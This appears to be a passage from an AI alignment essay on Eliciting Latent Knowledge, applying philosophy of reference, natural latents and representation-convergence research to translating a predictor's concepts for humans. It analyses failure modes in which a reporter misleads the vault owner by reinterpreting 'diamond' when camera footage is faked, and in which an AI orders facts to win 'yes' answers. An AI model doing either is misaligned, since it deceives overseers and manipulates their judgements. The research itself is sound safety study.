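*Whither Experimental Semantics?* (Devitt, 2012) argues that experimenters should mostly stop asking ordinary people for opinions about reference and test how they use words instead. One way is elicited production, in which participants hear a story and then use a name from it themselves. *The Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt and Porot, 2018) used this method and concluded that the results counted decisively against the classical description theories. Evidence about usage is more relevant to ELK than opinions about reference, because the vault's owner uses the word "diamond" but probably has no opinion about what makes it refer.

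### Water in two senses

Tobia and colleagues suspected that people's answers about Twin Earth looked confused because the questions forced them to choose. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read about a liquid, a metal or an animal with a different hidden nature from its counterpart on Earth, and picked one of three statements. The third was a compromise. For water, it granted that the liquid is water in one sense, but added that "ultimately, if you think about what it really means to be water", there is another sense in which it isn't. These were the choices when the thing looked exactly like its counterpart:

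| Thing on Twin Earth | "It is" | "It is not" | "In a sense it is, but ultimately not truly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid like water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Metal like gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Animal like a tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% |

When the liquid neither looked nor behaved like water, 81% said flatly that it wasn't water. So appearance makes a large difference, which it shouldn't if only the hidden nature counts.

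Only a quarter of the people asked about water gave Putnam's answer, that the liquid is not water. Under the compromise answer, however, the hidden nature still determines what the liquid "ultimately" or "really" is. Counting the people who chose the compromise, 79% accepted that in some sense the liquid isn't water, and 75% accepted that in some sense it is.

Someone who is unsure may also find it safe to choose a long statement that concedes something to everyone. To check this, Tobia and colleagues had 182 other people rate the statement's two halves separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the thing looked like its counterpart, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that it belonged to the kind and 4.39 for the claim that it didn't, both only slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues admit that people may simply see the liquid as a borderline case, just as a man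 of five foot eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall.

Their evidence about context is more useful for ELK. Among another 456 participants, some were told that a university had to supply its students with water for a science test, and others that a town required approval for home pools of water. People were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid "water" under the town's rule. They were also more willing to call genetically modified salmon "salmon" at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. This result held for 150 people online and for 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so it probably isn't just carelessness. However, context explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in the ratings.

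Some owners who want only sparkle might therefore call a moissanite a diamond, rather than say "It isn't a diamond, but it'll do." A reporter with information about why the owner is asking could use the sense of "diamond" that fits that purpose, but it would have to detect when the owner also cares about the other sense.

Tobia and colleagues favour the view that people have two separate criteria, one for hidden nature and one for appearance. They cite several studies, including Genone and Lombrozo (2012), that found hidden nature isn't people's only criterion. They also cite Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in which the same kind terms seemed to refer causally on some occasions and by description on others.

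*Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), by Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, fits less well with the idea that people switch between two senses of a word. In its three experiments, both appearance and underlying nature strongly affected what people counted as members of a kind, and the more a new sample resembled the standard ones, the more willing people were to apply the word. This gradual change looks more like the result of a single criterion that blends the two factors, although averaging over people who switch senses at different points could also produce it.

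### A placeholder for a hidden nature

Hidden natures clearly matter to most people, even those who can't say what the hidden nature of water or gold is. A possible explanation is psychological essentialism, the theory that people *believe* the members of a kind share an essence, a hidden nature that makes them what they are. The belief can be a placeholder, in that someone can be sure all tigers have something in common under the skin without having any idea what it is.

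If the theory is right, much of the dispute between the two standards may disappear. A person's world model would already contain a latent variable for whatever hidden nature the samples share, even if the person knew no chemistry. A translation that preserved that variable's role would have to apply "gold" only to things with the same nature as other gold, which is the externalist's answer. Archimedes seems to have been using such a variable when he asked whether a metal could pass the usual tests and still not be gold.

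How well this works depends on how the placeholder fits into the rest of the model. Take Putnam's metal that passes every ancient Greek test for gold, and suppose that a Greek buyer's tests fit it 1,000 times better as "gold" than as "not gold". The buyer also expects that a complete investigation, if anyone could carry one out, would find the same hidden nature in every piece of gold. Let p be the chance the buyer gives to finding a different nature in a piece that really is gold, and suppose the buyer is certain that it would turn up in anything else. The AI knows that the investigation would find a different nature in this metal, so the metal now fits "gold" better than "not gold" by a factor of

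1,000 × p

If p is 1 in 100, the factor is 10 and the latent-variable standard still counts the metal as gold. If p is 1 in 10,000, the factor is 1/10 and the metal doesn't count as gold. If p is zero, it doesn't count however many ordinary tests it passes. So the two standards agree reliably only if the variable means sharing the hidden nature and everything else is just evidence for that. A belief about hidden natures that people weigh against their other beliefs isn't enough.

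*Concepts and Reference* (Jylkkä 2008) defends a theory with this structure, in which the concept of a natural kind has two parts. The core is a placeholder belief that the members share some underlying nature, and it alone determines what the concept refers to. The other part is a set of identification procedures, such as a picture of a typical member or memories of particular ones, which help people recognise members but can fail. A robot might match someone's picture of a cat perfectly and still not be a cat. This division also provides a rule, missing from Kosoy's sketch, for telling which beliefs belong to the fixed part of a person's model and which are only hypotheses.

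Jylkkä reaches the theory by asking what philosophers are doing when they consult their intuitions. Suppose someone heats gold until it becomes a gas. The gas is no longer yellow, shiny or malleable, but most of us would say that it is still gold. Jylkkä points out that this intuition is a judgement about what belongs in a category, and psychologists use people's concepts to explain such judgements. If these intuitions determine what a word refers to, and concepts determine the intuitions, then concepts determine reference. A theory of concepts would explain the pattern in our intuitions that the philosopher's causal theory only describes.

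The weak step is the claim that intuitions determine reference. Jylkkä argues that they must, because otherwise they couldn't be evidence about it. But intuitions could be evidence about reference without determining it, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature without determining it. The latent-variable view doesn't depend on this step, because it requires only that people's models contain the core.

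Jylkkä's theory requires that people use their words as externalism predicts, but the evidence for this is mixed. Two experiments by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja supported a strict externalist theory over one on which kind terms are ambiguous. But *Reports from Twin Earth*, which Jylkkä and Haukioja wrote with a third researcher, found that appearance matters as well. Braisby and colleagues doubt that people believe in essences in any consistent way, and think that a hidden nature governs at most one of a word's several ordinary senses. If so, the placeholder exists, but the same word also stands for other variables, and a reporter has to work out which of them a question is about.

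### What the world supplies

An externalist can accept all of this and reply that a placeholder is an empty slot. Write N(x) for the hidden nature of x, and n* for the nature that most of the samples share. The rule in the person's head is then

x is water if and only if N(x) = n*

Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth both have this rule, but n* is H₂O for Oscar and XYZ for the other.

But the latent-variable standard already takes its values from the world rather than from the person's head. The actual state of the vault determines where the diamond is, so the world can equally determine what diamonds are made of. On either view, the reporter needs to know which samples the rule is about and what they are like.

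The externalist still has an advantage with people whose own models don't identify the right samples. Putnam couldn't tell elms from beeches, so his placeholder for elms would have to be something like "whatever nature the trees that people around here call 'elms' share". His model must therefore include other people's use of the word. Most adults' models probably do, at least implicitly. A small child's may not, and in that case the externalist can still rely on the chain of use, while the latent-variable standard finds nothing in the child's model that identifies elms.

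A placeholder for a hidden nature also won't help with things that nobody expects to have one. A contract is a contract because of the practice of lawyers and courts, not because of anything inside the paper. The same may be true of "theft" and "safe".

### Asking an informed speaker

An obvious way to find out which variable someone's word stands for is to tell them all the facts about a case and ask whether the word applies. Many of the experiments about robot cats and Twin Earth are versions of this test. It separates what a person means from what they believe, because once they know all the relevant facts, their answer can't be due to a mistake about them. If the owner knew what the stone on the pedestal was made of and where it came from, and still called it a "diamond", that would be good evidence that the word covers stones like it.

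Slezak, in *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year-Olds*, thinks the test misleads philosophers. The reader of a Twin Earth story knows what is in the lakes, but Oscar doesn't. Slezak argues that readers unknowingly adopt the view of an all-knowing narrator, and then credit Oscar's thoughts with a connection to the world that exists only from that point of view. On this account, the intuitive appeal of externalism is an illusion, like the one that makes two equal lines look unequal.

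This may be a fair warning about theories of what goes on in Oscar's head. It is less damaging for ELK, where the owner asks the AI questions because it is in something like the narrator's position.

A more serious problem is that telling people the facts can change the concept under test. Braisby and colleagues describe two ways someone might respond to learning that all cats are robots. The person could keep using the word for the things they have always called cats and revise their idea of what cats are, or keep the idea and conclude that there are no cats. On one of the accounts the paper discusses, the old concept doesn't determine which they choose, and the result will "depend on the whim of the subject". Their answer would then show what they have decided to mean from now on, not what they meant before.

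If so, how someone presents the facts could affect the decision. An owner who first hears that a stone is made of the same carbon as any other diamond, and only later that a factory made it last week, might call it a diamond. Another owner who hears the same facts in the reverse order might decide that the stone is a fake and treat its chemistry as a detail. An AI that explained the facts itself, and did better when owners said "yes", would have a reason to choose the order that produced that answer.

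Developers could guard against some of this by varying the order and wording, pointing out contradictions, and letting people revise their answers. If nearly everyone then gave the same answer, that would be strong evidence about what the word had meant all along. If they didn't, the reporter should describe the case instead of answering "yes" or "no". But these checks assume that people can understand the facts. If the thief has used a trick with transistors that no human understands, someone must first put it into words the owner knows, and choosing those words already requires a translation from the AI's model into the human's. This hardly matters for a missing diamond, because the owner can understand "It is in the thief's bag" without following the trick, but it matters a great deal when the question is whether the trick itself counts as tampering.

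## When must the two standards agree?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that a translation from the AI's model into a human one is guaranteed to exist for variables of a certain kind, and for no other kind. If a human concept is one of these variables, the two standards can disagree much less.

### Natural latents

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Alice could be the vault's owner and Bob the predictor. Both models make predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, which might be opposite ends of a room or the same room on different days. Alice's model uses a latent variable Λ to explain how X₁ and X₂ are connected. Bob's model uses Λ′, which may look nothing like Λ. The theorem relies on three conditions:

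- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: for any given value of the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, as psychologists assume the answers to a test are once the trait is fixed.
- Redundancy: either observable is enough to work out the latent variable, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

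A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, because almost any patch of the frame reveals it. But if the patches also share a shadow, the colour doesn't mediate between them, because they are still correlated once the colour is known.

Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that both of their latent variables mediate. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can then guarantee that Λ is a function of Λ′, whatever Λ′ is, if and only if Λ is natural.

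If Λ is natural, then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both equal Λ. Because Λ′ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Λ′, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. Λ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ′.

For the other direction, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob may use X₁ itself as the latent variable. X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. So if Λ has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Λ has to be a function of X₂ as well. The redundancy condition is that Λ is a function of each.

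### A coin and a gas

Most of the interesting natural latents are only approximate. The theorem covers these too, with errors measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant, because both batches usually have the same median.

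The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so there is roughly a 6% chance that it is close enough to one half to leave the other batch's median wide open. That suggests an error of about 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. The theorem's bound adds the error on mediation to twice the error on redundancy:

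0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

So anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median, even if they have never thought about medians. Tracking the errors for the two batches separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

Temperature is closer to the cases that make people worry about ELK. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, any moderately small chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates between chunks that are far apart, because the molecules move so chaotically that, at a given temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about those of a distant one. An AI might track molecules and have no variable for temperature, but if its variables explained how distant chunks of gas are related, they would still approximately determine the temperature.

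### Why the standards tend to coincide

A natural latent closely resembles the underlying nature in Putnam's same-kind rule. If we cut a stone in two, X₁ and X₂ can stand for everything an investigation could reveal about each half. Either half is enough to identify the material, so the material is redundant. The material doesn't explain everything the halves share, such as where the stone formed, so strictly it is only part of a natural latent. That doesn't matter for the translation, because the first half of the proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's variable and the mediation of Bob's.

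If the owner's variable for "diamond" stands for this material, any model that fully explains how the two halves are related determines the variable's value. The latent-variable standard takes that value as the correct answer, and the externalist standard, which judges answers by the material itself, gives the same result. Two natural latents over the same observables also determine each other, so the AI can't have another natural latent over them that carries different information. In such a case, it makes little difference whether a theory of concepts starts from the variable in the head or the pattern in the world.

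Moissanite is still a problem because the result depends on what the observables include. If X₁ and X₂ cover only the owner's three tests, both materials give the same results, so no function of those results can separate them. The owner and the AI could agree about these observables, but the translation would count moissanite as diamond. The owner may have no accurate expectations about observations detailed enough to separate the two materials, in which case the agreement that the theorem requires is missing.

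An owner with a placeholder for hidden natures could avoid this by expecting both halves of a stone to reveal the same nature and letting the AI's predictions determine what that nature is. The two standards must therefore agree when the owner's variable stands for something that each part of the evidence reveals, and the evidence is rich enough to distinguish the real thing from its imitations.

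### What the theorem leaves open

Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. But the predictor forecasts better than people do, so its forecasts will often differ from the guard's on the observations that matter.

Even if they agree, an approximate guarantee can fail in just the cases ELK is about. Suppose the guard has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. The guard still gives theft and camera tampering a 1% chance each, and gives plate tampering its own independent 1% chance. D, the variable for whether the diamond is there, then mediates exactly between the two readings. The guard starts with about 0.081 bits of uncertainty about D, and one sensor's reading reduces this to about 0.0015 bits on average. D is very nearly a natural latent, and any variable that fully explains the two readings determines D to within about 0.003 bits.

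However, the camera's reading itself meets this condition. A predictor that represented only the picture on the screen would be within the bound but contain no information about whether a theft with flawless footage had occurred. The guard gives such a theft a probability of one in ten thousand, so these cases barely affect an average. A real predictor has to account for far more than two readings, but any failure that is rare enough can still have little effect on its average.

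The theorem also guarantees only that a function exists, not that anyone can find it. If Bob's variable were an unbreakable encryption of Alice's, it would still determine hers, but nobody could work out hers from it.

The existence of a function also doesn't settle which function matches a given word. The stone on the pedestal has a material, a colour and a shape, and each of these may be redundant over some set of observations. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world. Externalism can help here, because a word's history is evidence about which part of the world people were dealing with when they used it.

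Finally, a suitable natural latent may not exist. For example, the heights of two siblings are correlated, but neither height alone is enough to determine what makes them correlated. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of that function.

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by someone studying the theory, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for relying on a handful of examples, such as gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins, and rarely discussing anything as abstract as friendship, loyalty or goodness. The post proposes a list of concepts to work through more carefully, from balls, oranges and a dog called Fido to monogamy and consciousness.

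Readers of the post suggested harder cases. One doubted that "chair" is natural, since a stool, a rocking chair and an airplane seat may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another suggested "honesty" and wondered whether someone who sets a trap for ants is being dishonest. A third replied that the meanings of words like "honesty", "pest" and "contamination" include approval or disapproval. An ambush in war might match other kinds of dishonesty in every other respect and still be a borderline case, because people sometimes approve of ambushes. "Theft" and "safe", which the vault's owner would need, seem closer to these words than to "temperature".

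### Too many interpretations

Natural latents offer some hope of a unique translation, but two philosophical arguments suggest that too many translations would fit. W. V. O. Quine imagined translating an unknown language whose speakers utter a particular sentence whenever a rabbit appears. The sentence could mean "There's a rabbit", but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, it could also mean "There are undetached rabbit parts". Pointing at a rabbit doesn't settle which is meant, because a rabbit is present exactly when its undetached parts are. Asking the speakers doesn't settle it either, because their answers need translating too.

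Quine's general method replaces every object with another and adjusts the predicates to match. Let π be a one-to-one replacement of this kind:

- A name that used to refer to x now refers to π(x).
- A predicate now applies to π(x) exactly when it used to apply to x.

Every sentence keeps its truth value. Quine judged a translation by how smoothly it lets people deal with one another, and thought that more than one could succeed.

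This kind of indeterminacy doesn't harm a reporter's users, because a guard who asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal gets the same "yes" or "no" under either interpretation. The theorem about natural latents leaves a similar indeterminacy. D and its opposite, "the diamond is gone", carry the same information, so the theorem doesn't distinguish them, but one clear case in the training set is enough to show which value means "yes".

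Hilary Putnam made a more threatening argument in *Models and Reality* (1980), five years after publishing Twin Earth. He claims that nothing in people's use of a language could give its words definite referents, if those referents are thought of as "out there" independently of any description. He imagines an ideal scientific theory that fits every observation anyone will ever make and has every other virtue scientists want. If the theory is consistent, a theorem of logic guarantees that some assignment of objects to its words makes all its sentences true. If the world contains enough objects, they can serve as the referents. The theory then seems unable to be false, whatever else the world is like. This is close to Newman's objection to defining things by their roles, applied to a whole language at once.

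A training process could take advantage of this by searching for an interpretation of the predictor's internal state that makes the labellers' answers true. Truth under at least one interpretation is called model-theoretic truth, and it is easy to achieve because there are so many interpretations. One of them connects "diamond" with the predictor's variables for diamonds, while another might connect it with the variables for eggs and reinterpret other words to compensate.

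More labels and a preference for simplicity would rule out many of these scrambled interpretations. But they might not rule out a reporter that predicts what a human would answer and then constructs an interpretation that makes the answer true. If the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it, this reporter's interpretation could make "the diamond" refer to whatever is producing the picture. Its answer that the diamond is still there would be true under that interpretation, but would mislead the guard as badly as the human simulator's answer.

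### Causes and natural properties

An externalist will reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not dogs or cherries, had the right causal connection with people's use of the word. Putnam rejects this reply, although he helped develop the causal theory. He argues that putting the theory into words "is just adding more theory". An interpretation that scrambles "cat" can also scramble "causes" and still make every sentence of the causal theory true. He also points out that his earlier theory and Kripke's assumed that people could already single out a thing to name, and didn't explain how.

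Putnam's own solution is that people understand a language by mastering ways of verifying its sentences, so no gap between words and things arises. He allows these methods to belong to a whole community and to change over time. Even so, the solution is awkward for ELK, which is about questions whose answers nobody can verify.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answers the "more theory" objection by distinguishing two requirements on an interpretation. The first, which is easy to meet, is that it make the sentences of the causal theory true. The second, which is the one externalists intend, is that it conform to the theory, so that the things it assigns to words actually have the right causal connection with how the words are used. Lewis admits that a sceptic can keep asking what the words of each reply refer to, and that nobody can win an argument on those terms, but he thinks this is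 a fact about arguments, not about reference.

If developers ask a reporter, "Do your answers depend on the predictor's information about the diamond?", some interpretation will make "yes" true. To find out whether the answers really depend on that information, the developers can change that part of the predictor's state and see whether the answers change. Formal methods for comparing the causal structure of two models work in much the same way. The developers could also track when each of the predictor's variables first appeared in training and what data led to it, which would be a kind of Kripkean history for the AI's concepts.

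Most philosophers seem to side with Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, though Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have defended more sophisticated versions of Putnam's argument. The encyclopedia also describes Michael Resnick's argument for Lewis's side, which is that Putnam needs every requirement on an interpretation to have a counterpart that the theory itself can state, but some requirements have none. For example, no consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences.

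Lewis thinks the scrambled interpretations are ruled out because the world itself makes some things better candidates for reference than others, not because of causal connections. He prefers to treat those connections as part of the descriptions people associate with words, and descriptions alone can't answer Putnam. Bits of gold are better candidates than an arbitrary collection because they are objectively alike. One of his poor candidates is a single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

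Candidate referents can be more or less natural. Lewis considers the fundamental properties of physics the most natural, and ranks others by how long a chain of definitions connects them to physics. Cats and pencils need long chains, but scrambled categories need much longer ones. The best interpretation balances choosing natural referents against making what people say come out true.

That balance is useful for ELK because an interpretation that makes some of the labellers' answers false can be better than one that makes them all true. If someone wrongly labelled a few flawless thefts as "yes", taking "diamond" to refer only to diamonds could still be better than taking it to refer to diamonds and convincing pictures of them. The balance also combines the two standards by using both people's beliefs and the natural groupings in the world. It gives the latent-variable standard the limit on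 candidates needed to answer Newman's objection, and it helps determine which kind of sameness matters for the externalist standard.

But someone would have to measure naturalness, and definitions in terms of physics are hardly a practical way to do it. Another way, based on natural latents, is to measure how much one part of the data reveals about the rest, though the two measures might not always agree. Some indeterminacy would also remain. Lewis suspects that undetached rabbit parts are only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all. The choice between these makes no difference to a reporter, but "infection" and "something harmful that gets into the body" may both be fairly natural too, and the choice between them determines whether the poisoned guests suffered from miasma.

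### Do trained networks share concepts?

Alice can use the theorem to work out which of her variables can be translated, but it doesn't prove that real AI systems use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect that many do. A natural latent contains the least information that explains the connection between two observables, so it suits a system that can pass only a little information from one stage to the next. It also contains all the information the observables share, so it suits a system that must work with unreliable individual inputs.

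This is part of what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis, as set out in *The Pragmascope Idea*, is that distant parts of the world mostly affect one another through fairly simple summaries, that many kinds of mind converge on those summaries, and that people recognise them as familiar things or concepts. In a comment on that essay, Wentworth agrees that nobody has yet definitively shown the convergence. Wentworth also describes some rough tests on small networks that generate images. When two of these networks produced nearly the same image, the ways it could vary were roughly the same in both. Separate parts of an image also depended on the same few internal directions, as the hypothesis predicts.

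For larger models, the usual starting point is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models grow and improve, their internal representations become more alike, even between image and text models, because they all approach a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers can test this by finding each input's nearest neighbours in two models' representations and counting how many neighbours appear in both.

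*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and counts similarities between models and the human brain as part of it. It also says that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to. Comparisons with the brain matter most for ELK, since two AI systems could agree with each other and still share no concepts with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains and models approach the same representation, factors such as a model's size and competence should correlate with a closer match to brain activity.

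More recent results are mixed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that more capable models come to share relations among their representations, including those beyond close neighbours. But the convergence became much weaker as the tests required closer agreement on distances. The same pattern appeared in models of video and text.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more negative. It compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they converged mostly in the stages that process the input, before they reach a decision. The models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Training made them less alike, lowering their similarity from 0.864 to 0.612 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data, not to a common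 model of reality. It compares this with mammals, whose early visual systems are similar across species, although the systems that use vision for planning and movement differ greatly.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) question the original measurements. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that some of the apparent alignment may come from the greater scope for chance correlations rather than from convergence on a shared reality.

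*The Concept of Representation in ML* also argues that measures of similarity can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose some activity in an animal's brain occurs when it sees a horse, but also when it sees a cow on a dark night. Correlations alone can't show whether the activity represents horses and is sometimes mistaken, or represents horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights and is always right. Similarly, two predictors could have perfectly matching variables that both stand for "a diamond or a flawless picture of one". The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks. In the vault, that might separate the two readings, because a new camera or a visitor would reveal a difference between a diamond and a picture.

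Researchers have done little of this for models like the SmartVault's predictor. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that work on the hypothesis has mostly dealt with static data such as images and text, and has hardly explored how models represent the effects of actions. The results so far give some reason to expect that a large predictor will have a usable variable for diamonds in ordinary footage. They are much weaker evidence that this variable will still track the diamond when a thief has made the footage look ordinary, because a similarity score averaged over ordinary inputs would barely change if the variable failed in such cases.
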